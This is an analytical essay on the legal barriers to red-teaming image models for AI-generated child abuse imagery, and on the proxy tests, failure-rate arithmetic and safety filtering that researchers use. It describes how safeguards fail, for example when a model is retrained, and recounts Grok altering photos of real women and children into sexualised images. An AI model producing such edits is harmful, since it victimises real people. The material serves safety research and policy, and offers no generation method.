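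Possession may also lead to worse crimes. Offenders use abuse images to groom children, and some people may go from looking at images to abusing a child. The argument is that punishing possession prevents some of these later crimes. In 2002 the Supreme Court required a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse before it would accept a ban on this ground. The judges in *Anderegg* complained that the government had merely repeated its old case, then looked at some of the research themselves. They cited a 2021 study in which the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of possession offenders had also engaged in aggravating conduct, before or during the possession offence. That figure doesn't establish that the images caused the conduct, and it covers only people whom the authorities caught. In an earlier report, the commission said that most research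 did not find that viewing such images, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sex offences.

Defenders of the law can reasonably argue that no ethical experiment could settle the matter and that legislators shouldn't have to wait for one. But the argument is a weak reason to punish a genuine tester who wants the pictures only to count them.

The argument from proof concerns that proviso. Any offender can say that he was doing research, and a jury may believe him, so prosecutors want a law that requires them to prove only that he knowingly had the material. Georgia similarly argued in *Stanley* that it needed a possession ban because distribution was hard to prove. The Court doubted that distribution was so hard to prove and added that such difficulties would not have justified the ban anyway.

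AI has also made it harder to prove that a photograph shows a real child, because a defendant can now claim that a computer generated it. In 2002 the Court refused to let the government ban lawful images just to make it easier to prosecute people for unlawful ones. Justice Thomas agreed with the outcome, but warned that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if technology ever thwarted these prosecutions. The concurring judges in *Anderegg* wrote that, according to some experts, technology may already be doing so.

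A genuine tester can help with both problems by registering her study before it starts, logging every request, and labeling each file with the model that made it. An offender might register too, but he would then have to let inspectors look at his computer. Difficulty of proof is therefore a good reason to require testers to register, but not to refuse them altogether.

None of these decisions was based on the risk of leaks, though that may be the hardest argument for a tester to answer. Whatever her motives, a thief or a careless colleague could leak her files, and nobody can recall a file once it has spread. The state could punish careless storage instead, but only after the damage. The damage from a leak depends on the model. Suppose a thief steals the pictures from the hypothetical study of an image model. If anyone can download that model and make similar pictures, the theft adds little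 to what offenders already have. It adds more if the developer hasn't released the model or the thief also gets the requests that worked. Even a leaked picture of a child who doesn't exist could waste police time, because investigators might search for the child. Secure storage and early deletion reduce these risks, but early deletion also leaves other researchers with less to check.

When the images depict no real person, the strongest arguments for punishing possession are those about leaks and proof. Both support strict conditions on how testers work more than they support a complete ban.

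### Do pictures of nobody harm children?

Many child-protection researchers think that the Supreme Court was too quick to treat virtual images as victimless. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, list seven kinds of harm from AI abuse images:

- Some show real children, including past victims.
- Offenders use them to groom or blackmail children.
- They may make abuse seem normal.
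- They may draw new people into offending.
- Teenagers make them of classmates.
- They make it harder for police to find children who need help.
- People sell them, which rewards further production.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues respond to a view that the philosophers Moen and Sterri explored in 2018, before today's image generators existed. On this view, making or using sexual material may not be inherently harmful if it involves no real child, and some people might use it instead of abusing one. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that widely used generators learned from datasets that included abuse images, so real children are involved from the start. They also reject the comparison with giving addicts a controlled supply of a drug, because a clinic can measure the dose and supervise the patient, while someone alone with an image generator can make unlimited and increasingly violent material.

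Their evidence is strongest where a real child is the target. They cite an analysis of financial sexual extortion reports in which 11% of the cases with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images. But Moen and Sterri's argument concerns material that involves no real child, so it doesn't cover those cases.

The evidence that wholly invented pictures lead people to abuse children is much weaker. The paper relies partly on a 2022 study of people who used abuse images, in which heavier users were more likely to seek contact with children. Those people may have used more images because they were already more interested in contact. Some population studies associate wider access to pornography with fewer sexual offences, though the paper notes that these are natural experiments and hard to interpret. It also acknowledges that there is little evidence directly linking offending to the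 belief that images are harmless, and it leaves open whether carefully controlled material of some other kind could help certain people avoid offending.

The two sides mostly disagree about who has to prove their case. Ó Ciardha and colleagues want "extraordinary evidence" from anyone who calls the images harmless. In American law, the government has to justify a ban on protected speech, so weak evidence on both sides favours the speaker. A child-safety agency could sensibly take the opposite approach, because it may do more damage by ignoring a real danger than by guarding against an imaginary one.

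The answer matters much less for testing, because nearly all of the seven harms require someone to circulate the pictures, use them against a child or seek them out for sexual reasons. A study that keeps its pictures locked up and avoids real likenesses does none of these. Its staff could still find the work distressing, which is a reason to let software sort the images where possible.

### What judges would demand of a research exemption

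How closely American judges scrutinize a law depends largely on the kind of speech it restricts. The First Amendment does not protect pictures of real abused children, so a legislature needs little more than a rational reason to ban them and can probably refuse researchers any exemption. It has similar freedom to ban obscene synthetic pictures, except that people have a right to keep them at home. The First Amendment does protect synthetic pictures that are not obscene.

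Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content. The government must show that it has a compelling interest, such as preventing child abuse, and that no less restrictive rule would serve that interest as well. If Congress again banned all realistic synthetic abuse images, obscene or not, the government would have to explain, among other things, why it couldn't exempt registered testers who store the images securely and delete them on time. This would be harder if it had already exempted police contractors or AI companies, because it would have admitted that some people outside government can hold the material safely. The government could more easily justify refusing to exempt people who merely claim to be doing research, since anyone could claim that.

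Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding, and courts use it mainly for laws that burden speech while aiming at something else. The Supreme Court applied it in 2025 when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it does not have to be the least restrictive option. A state could argue that a ban on generating images regulates conduct, that a rule without exceptions is easier for police to enforce, and that testers may still use proxies and publish what they find. To win, a researcher would probably need to show that the ban blocks important findings and that exempting testers would do little harm to the state's interest. The main dispute would be over the proxy test, as it would be in Europe.

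The European Court of Human Rights applies a proportionality test rather than fixed levels of scrutiny. The test, under which the Swedish journalists lost, weighs the state's gain from restricting speech against the speaker's loss. The court can accept a rule that has no exceptions. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a British ban on political advertising on television, in part because Parliament had carefully examined the alternatives. A legislature that had considered exempting AI testers and decided against it would therefore be in a stronger position than one that had never considered them.

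France punishes possession of AI-generated abuse images even if no real person appears in them, according to a 2025 justice ministry statement reported in Clubic's *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles sans tomber sous le coup de la loi ?* A French tester convicted under this law could argue at the European Court of Human Rights that her own conviction was disproportionate, without having to overturn the law itself. But she could bring that complaint only after losing in the French courts, so it would give her no assurance before she started the test.

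## American law on testing image models for child abuse imagery

Two federal statutes create legal risk for anyone in the United States who tests whether an image model will produce child abuse pictures, and neither contains an exception for testing. Section 2252A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes people who knowingly receive, distribute or possess what it still calls child pornography. The definition, in section 2256, covers images of real children, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child.

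The other statute, section 1466A, is titled *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg under this 2003 law. It covers drawings and cartoons as well as realistic pictures, applies even if the child never existed, and punishes both producing and possessing an image.

Federal law reaches only conduct with some interstate connection, but that requirement rarely helps a tester. Making the picture with materials that have crossed a state or national border is enough to meet it, and most computers contain such parts.

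### When the offence begins

A university team would commit no federal image offence by downloading a general-purpose model. Downloading a version that offenders have specialised for making child abuse imagery is legally riskier in some states. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed for producing such imagery, according to Mai and colleagues, and Texas bans developing or distributing an AI system solely to produce it.

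Federal liability can begin with the team's first request, before any picture exists, because both statutes punish attempts as severely as completed offences. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that anyone who prompts a model for child abuse imagery is technically requesting the production of child pornography. A prosecutor would have to prove that the tester meant to get an illegal picture, but the research plan that shows she is a genuine scientist would probably also prove that intent.

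| What the tester does | Likely federal charge | Prison term, first offence | Does the small-number defence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for an obscene image and gets nothing | Attempted production | 5 to 20 years | No |
| Makes an obscene image on her own computer | Production | 5 to 20 years | No |
| Gets an image from a model on a company's server | Receipt | 5 to 20 years | No |
| Views or keeps an image | Possession, or access with intent to view | Up to 10 years, or 20 if the child is under 12 or prepubescent | Only with fewer than three images |
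| Sends an image to a reviewer | Distribution | 5 to 20 years | No |

Congress added the five-year minimum in 2003. Lawrence Matthews, a radio journalist, was sentenced to 18 months for trading images in the 1990s, and a judge would have much less room for leniency today. In 2008 Congress extended the possession offence to people who access an image intending to view it, so a tester cannot avoid the offence by looking at pictures without saving them. If software counts the pictures and nobody looks at them, the access charge seems to fail, but ordinary possession still applies while the files are on the team's disk.

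Both statutes require the defendant to act "knowingly", which means knowing what the pictures are. The defendant's reason for having them doesn't matter, as it didn't in Matthews's case. Unlike the Ohio law in *Osborne*, the federal statutes contain no exemption for scientists.

The nearest equivalent to a research defense is the obscenity test's protection for works with serious scientific value. Under section 1466A, the only part of that test that applies to the most graphic images is whether they lack serious value. A researcher could argue that her pictures have value as data. A prosecutor would answer that the value lies in how many such pictures the model produced, not in any single picture. The researcher's argument has some chance of succeeding, but few university lawyers would let a team rely on it to start work.

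Section 2252A also provides a defence to receipt, distribution and possession charges if no actual minor was used to produce the image. The defendant has to prove this, and must notify the court at least 14 days before trial, including the substance of any expert evidence. The defence doesn't cover altered pictures of identifiable children. Congress adopted the present version in 2003, and it is hard to apply to today's models. A model that generates an image of an invented child may have been trained on photographs of thousands of real children, and the statute doesn't make clear whether that counts as "using" them. A developer could offer its training records as evidence, but a university team testing somebody else's model usually doesn't have those records.

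### The defence for one or two images

Both statutes contain a narrow defence to possession charges, listed in the table as the small-number defence. The defendant must have had fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, either taken reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and given it access to them. She must not have kept any image or let anyone other than the agency see it.

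The number three appears to be left over from earlier law. Until 1998, the neighbouring section 2252 punished possession only when it involved three or more items. Congress then lowered the threshold to one and added the defence in the same act.

This defense suits an employee who sees an illegal picture by accident, which can happen because models sometimes generate explicit material that nobody asked for. It is nearly useless for a deliberate study. If a model fails on 5% of requests, the tester will reach her third picture after about 60 requests on average (3 ÷ 0.05), and the hypothetical study needs about 1,825 requests. If she deleted each picture before making the next, she would never have three at once, but she would struggle to argue that she acted in good faith, would still face the production charge, and couldn't show the pictures to a reviewer.

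### What the companies say about the law

OpenAI wrote in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that red-teaming AI models with child sexual abuse material, "even simulated", is illegal in the United States, and that this makes its safeguards harder to test. The legal claim is slightly too broad, because the First Amendment protects some purely virtual images, though Lawfare notes that nearly all sexually explicit images of children would count as obscene. Treating all such testing as illegal is still sound practical advice, because a tester can't know in advance which images a model will produce.

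OpenAI has an interest in the strict reading, which helps explain any gaps in its testing and supports the legal protection it requested in the same statement. That statement mentions no tester whom prosecutors have charged. But people outside the large AI companies describe the same difficulty. An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that Thorn would do more testing if the law were clearer. When Thorn's own models perform badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to hold the material. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that her research group had found the same fear of prosecution among company employees, who "don't want to go to prison for doing their jobs". These accounts are good evidence that the law deters testing, but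 weaker evidence that prosecutors would charge a tester who went ahead.

In 2024 several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed to principles from Thorn that include red-teaming for AI-generated abuse images. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child exploitation material, but did not explain how. Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators and found that only OpenAI's two Sora models reported any evaluation for CSAM. Other developers may have tested without reporting it, so outsiders can't tell whether the law stops companies from testing or only from disclosing their tests.

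Tests sometimes produce illegal pictures, even when testers use only lawful stand-ins. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, addresses this in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). In the United States, companies must report such pictures to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the national reporting hotline. The coalition has written a standard form for telling NCMEC that the picture came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. The form should save investigators some time, but it gives the tester no immunity. The small-number defence requires a report to "a law enforcement agency", and NCMEC may not count as one because it is a nonprofit.

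### Grok and the proposed safe harbour

On 24 December 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, could now edit images and video. Users of his social network X asked it to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or less, and it often did. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis in one ten-minute period. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries began investigating.

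In her *New York Times* article *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (12 January 2026), Pfefferkorn used the scandal to argue for a federal safe harbour. Companies can close a loophole only after finding it, and she argued that they are afraid to look because the law doesn't properly distinguish testers from "malicious users" (quoted in Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw*, 2026). She cited a precedent from computer security, where people who looked for flaws in good faith used to risk prosecution under the federal hacking statute. The Justice Department waited until 2022, after major attacks by Russian hackers, to tell prosecutors not to charge them. She wanted Congress to hold hearings and act sooner this time.

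The precedent is good, but Grok is a poor example of the problem, because Pfefferkorn's argument works better for a company that wants to test and can't. Federal law punishes distributing intimate images of adults but not making them, so xAI could have lawfully learned that its safeguards were failing by asking Grok to undress a consenting adult employee. It also had warning months earlier, when about a dozen people who worked on training Grok told Business Insider that users kept requesting abuse images. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI wants a much safer model. Pfefferkorn herself contrasted xAI's inaction with how quickly it had intervened when Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler".

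She told Mithani that the best solution would be a short, tightly drafted statute. The Justice Department could instead publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute testers, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. Separate agreements between the department and individual companies would take too long to negotiate. A comfort letter also wouldn't prevent lawsuits, because Section 2252A lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for damages, and prosecutors can't waive that right on behalf of a child whose face appears in a test image.

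### Action in the states and Congress

Mithani reports that Arkansas and other states have exempted adversarial testing from their laws on possessing abuse images. Mai and colleagues list no state exemptions, so the two accounts conflict. Even if Mithani is right, a state can exempt testers only from its own laws. A tester in Arkansas could still be prosecuted under federal law, where the offence carries the five-year minimum sentence.

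A federal safe harbour wouldn't stop states from prosecuting testers under their own laws unless Congress expressly overrode those laws. By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited abuse images.

OpenAI has campaigned for legal protection at the state and federal levels. In September 2025 it backed a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it described as protecting work to "detect, classify, monitor and mitigate" harmful AI content. That wording does not clearly cover making the content. In its child safety blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI was more direct, asking states for a safe harbour that includes red-teaming and the federal government for clear protection for image tests conducted with the Justice Department. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah welcomed the blueprint,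 but added that such frameworks depend on specific commitments and on companies accepting accountability. Their endorsement is not entirely independent, because they chair a task force on which OpenAI is an industry co-chair.

The blueprint also proposes that states make clear that deliberately prompting a model for abuse images is a crime even if the model refuses. That would help police catch offenders who keep probing for a weakness. Testers also do this, so a state that adopted the proposal without the safe harbour would put them at greater legal risk.

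Congress had not created a safe harbour by November 2026, when Mai and colleagues were writing. The bills under discussion dealt with related problems. One, from Senators Cornyn and Kim, concerns abuse material in training data. Another, H.R. 1283, would ban AI-generated child pornography and had not moved beyond introduction by June, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

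The Safe Cloud Storage Act is the closest in form. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, and the House received it the next day. According to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), the bill would protect cloud companies that store abuse images for the police if they have a contract and meet set security requirements. It would not cover testers, who make images rather than store evidence. If it becomes law, though, Congress will have accepted that private companies can hold this material safely under certain conditions, and will find it harder to argue that testers never could.

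### Objections, and who would be covered

Offenders could try to abuse any safe harbour by claiming to be testers, so Pfefferkorn would protect only people whom a company employs or contracts to do the testing. Someone without such a job could not use the defence after the police found his collection. An offender could still get hired as a tester, so the company would have to supervise the work and log every request.

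A second objection is that a safe harbour would increase the number of abuse images. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt wrote in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that this material does harm as soon as someone creates it, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. If that is right, each of the roughly 91 pictures in the imaginary study does harm, and the safe harbour would permit all of them. Its supporters can answer that a released model with the same fault would make roughly 91 more for every 1,825 such requests from its users, and that nobody would lock those up or delete them. That is a good answer if the developer uses the results to fix the model. The law could make this a condition of protection, though OpenAI's blueprint doesn't propose it.

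Critics of the industry also fear that companies would use a safe harbour to excuse carelessness. *Sexual Exploitation is Exploding via Artificial Intelligence; Congress Needs to Act* (2026), a response to Grok by the campaign group NCOSE, accused Big Tech of "callousness and carelessness", and Pfefferkorn has encountered the view in Congress that technology companies deserve punishment rather than help. OpenAI proposes to exclude negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct from the safe harbour. The exclusion for "unlawful" conduct would need careful drafting, because generating the images is unlawful without the safe harbour and a badly worded exclusion could remove the protection.

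The better reply is to protect only the testing and leave the company fully liable for what its product does after release. Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what users post, already gives no protection against federal criminal charges. A company that had measured its model's failures and released it anyway would also find it harder to claim it did not know about them. Some companies may therefore be less eager to test than their public statements suggest.

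Pfefferkorn's employment condition would exclude the hypothetical university team unless the developer hired it. This would let the developer choose its own examiners, and it might insist on approving what they publish. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that the access programmes companies offer to researchers are an inadequate substitute for independent access, and a safe harbour available only by contract would have the same defect. The safe harbour in OpenAI's blueprint isn't clearly broader, since it is introduced as a protection for "providers".

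Kale and colleagues would let "vetted institutions", which could include universities, evaluate models securely. Someone would have to vet these institutions, and Kale and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would need rules against misuse, leaks and harm to the staff who see the images. They leave the details to policymakers. But they report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which offenders modify on their own computers. The original developer can't monitor or fix those copies, and has little reason to pay anyone to test them. If only developers' staff and contractors have legal protection, the models that offenders use most may go untested.

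## How developers test for images they may not create

Most AI safety methods include a step in which somebody handles examples of the harmful output. A developer might train a filter on such examples, or ask a model for them and count how often it complies. Kale and colleagues argue that for child abuse images the law rules out this step for almost everyone who builds or studies image models. They summarise the American position for four groups:

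| | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the images | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known images | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on the images | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate new images | No | No | No | Yes |

The bottom row, like OpenAI's similar statement, is slightly stricter than American law, which has some exceptions for developers. Under one of them, a company that finds abuse images on its own platform may in certain cases convert them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising what an image contains, and train a detector on those.

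Kale and colleagues list 15 unsolved research problems and mark the obstacles to each. Limits on data affect nine and limits on evaluation affect ten. Only one problem, how to reduce testers' exposure to the images, involves neither. Some of the data limits come from children's privacy law. The markings are the judgments of people who work in the field, several of them at Thorn. Nobody has measured how much research the limits have prevented.

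The team's review of 14 image and video generators also gives a reason to doubt that the law explains all the missing tests. Nine of the generators had a public model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its evaluations. Only three of the nine cards included any evaluation for explicit content in general, although a company can usually test for sexual images of invented adults without breaking the law. If developers don't publish the results of lawful tests, a change in CSAM law might not lead them to publish the results of CSAM tests.

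### Building a test from lawful parts

According to sources cited by Kale and colleagues, developers who report how they handle the problem say they either test stand-ins or avoid the subject. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, says much the same in its guide to red-teaming and adds that legal constraints "limit what testing can reveal", but it does not estimate how much testing misses as a result.

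A proxy test starts from a guess about why a model can produce the forbidden image. If the training data contained no abuse images, the most likely explanation is that the model learned what children look like from some pictures and what sex looks like from others, and can combine the two. The tester looks for a lawful pair of concepts that a model would have to combine in the same way. She trains a model on pictures of each concept, leaving out all or most pictures that show both. She then asks the model for the combination and has people or software count how often it appears. The last step is to infer that the forbidden pair would behave like the lawful one, and this is the only step she cannot check.

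Kale and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They trained image models on 4,000 pictures of people with one hair colour and no glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with glasses and a different hair colour. When the first group was blond, the models produced blond people in glasses, although no training picture showed one. The share of outputs with this combination rose from about 0.1% with 750 glasses pictures to 1.5% with 1,000.

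The team then changed how it generated pictures from the models and switched to black hair. The combination appeared in 27% of outputs after training on 250 glasses pictures, and in 9% after training on 64. The comparison with the earlier results is rough because the hair colour also changed. Still, a tester who used only the ordinary method on a model trained on so few glasses pictures would probably have almost never seen the combination, and might have called the model safe. Kale and colleagues use "propensity" for what a model tends to do and "capability" for what someone can get it to do with a better method. Offenders look for better methods, so safety testers need to measure capability, which is harder because they have to think of the method first.

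Cretu and colleagues also used glasses in their test, but they included children, which brought it closer to the real case. They examined the safeguard of removing children from training data that also includes adult sexual content. Child-protection groups recommend this, and several large companies have pledged to do it. The team compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best one found 94% of them, so it would miss millions in a collection of billions. The team then trained models from scratch on filtered versions of two public datasets, prompted them for pictures of children wearing glasses, and recruited people online to judge whether each picture showed one.

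Filtering made the task harder but did not prevent it. A user needed at most 12 requests for a 95% chance of at least one success, which implies that between 22% and 24% of requests worked on the better-protected model. The children looked about 15 on average, seven to eight years older than those from unfiltered models. Further training on pictures of children removed nearly all the protection. When the researchers adapted models to draw one particular child, filtering made no detectable difference, but that part of the study covered only three children and five raters.

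The researchers also tested what would happen if a filter missed nothing. They needed a subject the model could not have seen, so they chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released in November 2022, after the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained. No request produced the character. After further training on 200 pictures of it, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in up to 87 of 100 attempts. Even a perfect filter therefore seems to protect a model only if users can't retrain it.

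These results are good evidence against a safeguard, but the same method would give much weaker evidence in favour of one. If the filtered models had never drawn a child in glasses, that would not have shown that they would never draw an abuse image.

Cretu and colleagues chose glasses as a proxy because glasses alter a child's appearance, which they hoped would imitate the way a model composes an abuse image. They acknowledge that a picture of someone in glasses shows a face, which an abuse image may not, and that their test used clothed children and ignored body poses. They say they can't confirm that the two cases are similar, because generating abuse images is illegal where they work. The proxy could overstate the danger, because abuse images are more complex to generate, or understate it, because offenders are persistent.

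The stand-ins that Mai and colleagues describe have similar gaps. Researchers use adult nudity, or innocent content involving children, in place of CSAM. A model could pass each test and still fail when the two kinds of content are combined. Mai and colleagues also cite work in which developers thought they had erased a model's ability to produce nudity, but image-editing operations restored it. A safeguard that works on typed requests may therefore fail when a user uploads a photograph.

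### What a clean result is worth

When the law allows a direct test, the result is easy to understand. In one audit that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers asked 155 face-swapping services to put faces onto nude images, and 70% complied. Researchers cannot lawfully measure the equivalent rate for images of children.

Suppose a tester did have permission. She sends a model 3,000 requests, chosen to resemble what users send, and gets no illegal images. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Her test can't rule out a rate just under 0.1%, which would produce almost 10,000 illegal images from 10 million similar requests.

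Her result also provides little evidence about an offender who keeps trying. Cretu and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to the offender. If each request succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n requests is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 0.1%, an offender needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of success, which takes roughly four hours at five seconds a picture. In general, if none of n tests succeeds, that supports the claim that an offender who sends similar requests would need at least about n of them.

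Cretu and colleagues suggest that a developer might set a target such as 20 years of effort. At five seconds a picture, that is about 126 million requests, and a tester relying on sampling alone would need as many clean results to confirm that the target was met. A company with 1,000 suitable machines could generate that many pictures in about a week. A university team almost certainly couldn't, so legal permission alone would not enable it to test as thoroughly as the developer.

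Now suppose the tester has no permission and sends 3,000 requests for a lawful stand-in that the safeguard should block, and again nothing gets through. She has the same 0.1% bound, but it applies to the stand-in. To turn it into a bound on abuse images, she has to know how the two failure rates are related. If earlier research had established that the real rate is never more than five times the stand-in's rate, her bound would be 0.5%, or up to 50,000 illegal images in 10 million requests. If she knows nothing about the relationship, the real failure rate could be anything, even if she sent three million requests and all were blocked, because more requests reduce only the sampling error in the stand-in's rate.

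Someone could estimate the relationship between the two rates by running both tests on the same set of models. Mai and colleagues propose that organisations with legal authority repeat proxy procedures on real material to find out when the proxies work and when they fail. The British scheme for authorised testers could allow this once it operates. The estimate would still need regular checking, because if developers knew which proxy the testers used, they could train their models to pass that test, and the estimated relationship would no longer hold.

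Published test results often lack the information needed to calculate even a simple failure rate. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs are half of the total in 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% in 10 million. It also notes that experts who probe a model by hand are usually looking for new kinds of failure rather than representative numbers. The point about counts is correct, though the coalition's members have an obvious interest in persuading readers that a high count needn't mean a dangerous product. It applies equally to low counts. A company that says its experts tested for child exploitation and found few problems has not given a failure rate unless it also says what they tried and how many times.

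### Effects on filters, classifiers and resistance to retraining

Developers can remove known abuse images from training data by matching hashes, and they look for unknown ones with classifiers, which are programs that sort images into categories. Some images will still get through. To find out how many a developer can safely miss, a researcher would normally train several models, leaving a different number of abuse images in each one's training data, and see what each model could produce. CSAM law forbids this experiment because the researcher would need abuse images for training and would generate new ones in testing.

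The hair-and-glasses experiment is a substitute for testing with images that developers may not create. Kale and colleagues think the sharp threshold in their first set of results suggests that incomplete cleaning may help, but that the 9% success rate after only 64 pictures suggests the cleaning would have to be very thorough. They used small pictures of faces and a small model, and they leave open how the threshold changes in larger models. Cretu and colleagues found that success took fewer requests on the larger of their two datasets, which is a bad sign for commercial models trained on billions of pictures.

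The researchers also measured how filtering affects innocent requests, which anyone may lawfully test. On one dataset, the filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds had children in them. On both datasets, it drew older-looking women when asked for a "mother". Developers can therefore measure these side effects directly, but they have to use proxies to estimate the filter's benefit.

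The evidence on classifiers is mostly testimony. Kale and colleagues say that an accurate classifier needs data from real offenders, which most organisations don't have, and that those with access have no public benchmark for comparing their products. Staff who invent requests to train a filter may not phrase them as offenders do. Hotlines can help, since they may train detectors on the images they hold and can give outside developers limited, secure access. These claims are plausible, but the paper doesn't compare the accuracy of classifiers built with and without access, so the size of the loss in accuracy is unknown.

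Kale and colleagues consider retraining the most pressing problem, because offenders mainly use open models that they have adapted themselves. Researchers have tried to build models that lose their abilities when someone retrains them for a forbidden purpose. In many of these methods, the developer trains the model on the forbidden task and adjusts it until that training stops working. With abuse images, training the model this way would itself be a crime.

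The developer could test on substitute material, but would then have to show that the model's resistance to retraining holds for the prohibited images. She would also want to block only the combination of children and nudity, so that people could still retrain the model on children's book illustrations or on adult nudes. Kale and colleagues found almost no research on how to do that. They call for methods that don't require the harmful material.

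Tools that protect photographs are hard to test for the same reason. Some of them make changes to a picture that people can't see but that cause editing software to fail. To check whether such a tool stops software from turning a family photograph into a nude image of a child, someone has to try to make that image with the software.

Some detection methods avoid generating pictures. Mai and colleagues describe one that feeds random noise through a model fitted with an add-on file and uses the model's internal activity to judge whether the file specialises in CSAM. Another method measures how badly a model reconstructs pictures of things it isn't expected to have been trained on. Websites that host models could use such methods to screen uploads without producing anything illegal. So far, the methods can recognise a category of material but can't identify the person an add-on file depicts.

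Developing these methods is legally harder than using them, because researchers need some specialised models to study. Kale and colleagues warn that looking for models trained on CSAM may itself put researchers at risk, and Britain's ban on image generators would make it an offence to possess many of them. Websites could use lists of hashes for known abuse models to block exact copies, but compiling such a list can also mean visiting hidden sites devoted to child abuse.

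### Checking another team's work

Both glasses studies went through peer review, one at a machine learning conference and the other at a computer security conference. Cretu and colleagues published their code, so another team can repeat most of the work. For ethical reasons, they withheld the pictures they had labelled by hand as showing children, since someone could use them to check a tool for collecting photographs of children. They also promised, for the same reasons, to delete the models that could draw real children. Even a study that uses only lawful material can therefore be hard to repeat in full.

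A direct study would be much harder to review. Reviewers could examine the code, the choice of requests and the arithmetic, but they would have to trust the team's count, which depends on judgments about what each picture shows. Raters sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses. Whether an invented person looks 17 or 19 is harder to judge and has much greater legal consequences.

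A journal could ask an authorised laboratory to repeat the test and report only the numerical result. Reviewers would then be trusting two teams instead of one, which is an improvement if the second has no stake in the result. Such laboratories would be hard to find now because neither Britain nor the United States has a working exemption for testers.

Researchers may also choose to keep their findings private. Mai and colleagues imagine a team that builds a method for screening models and then discovers how to evade it. If the team publishes the weakness, offenders can use it, but if it doesn't, other organisations may rely on a faulty screen. Mai and colleagues think that describing tricks offenders already use widely does little harm, and that publishing an attack the team invented does more. They leave open whether detectors should go to everyone or only to vetted organisations. Researchers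 would still have to decide what to share even if every tester had legal protection, because possession laws don't force that choice on them.

### Liability for releasing a model

Researchers who publish a model with their paper also face the German legal risk mentioned earlier. To work out when it arises, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues had two prosecutors and two legal scholars analyse hypothetical cases in separate groups and then discuss their differences until they agreed. In the basic case, someone publishes a general-purpose image model for download, and a user in Germany makes realistic abuse images with it. The user is the main offender, but the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting.

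The prosecution must prove intent, so carelessness isn't enough for a conviction. But German law recognises a weak form of intent, in which a person foresees that a crime may result and accepts the risk. The state of the model's safeguards is therefore important evidence. Aiding and abetting is unlikely if they match the best current practice and reduce the risk to a tolerable level, but a court may conclude that the publisher accepted the risk if they are missing or out of date.

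Several precautions a researcher might take don't reliably protect her from liability. Terms of use that forbid abuse images don't protect her, and a prosecutor could cite them as proof that she foresaw the problem. German law can still apply if she hosts the model abroad, because in this field it can cover acts by foreigners in other countries. If someone else modifies and republishes the model, liability shifts mainly to that person, though she may still be liable.

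The analysis doesn't discuss its implications for testing, but some seem likely. A team that runs a proxy test, sees its model fail and publishes the model anyway gives a prosecutor evidence that it foresaw misuse. Skipping the test is also risky, since a prosecutor could argue that experienced developers know such models attract misuse. The safest course is to test, fix the failures and keep a record of both. It is unknown whether a court would accept a proxy test as proof of adequate safeguards, but such a test is probably the best proof a university can lawfully obtain.

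The risk of prosecution is hard to judge. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against the provider of an image model, and they accept that other experts on German law might disagree with them. As a historical example, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because the internet provider's customers had accessed child abuse material. A higher court overturned the conviction, but they say legislation didn't settle the legal position of internet providers until 2007.

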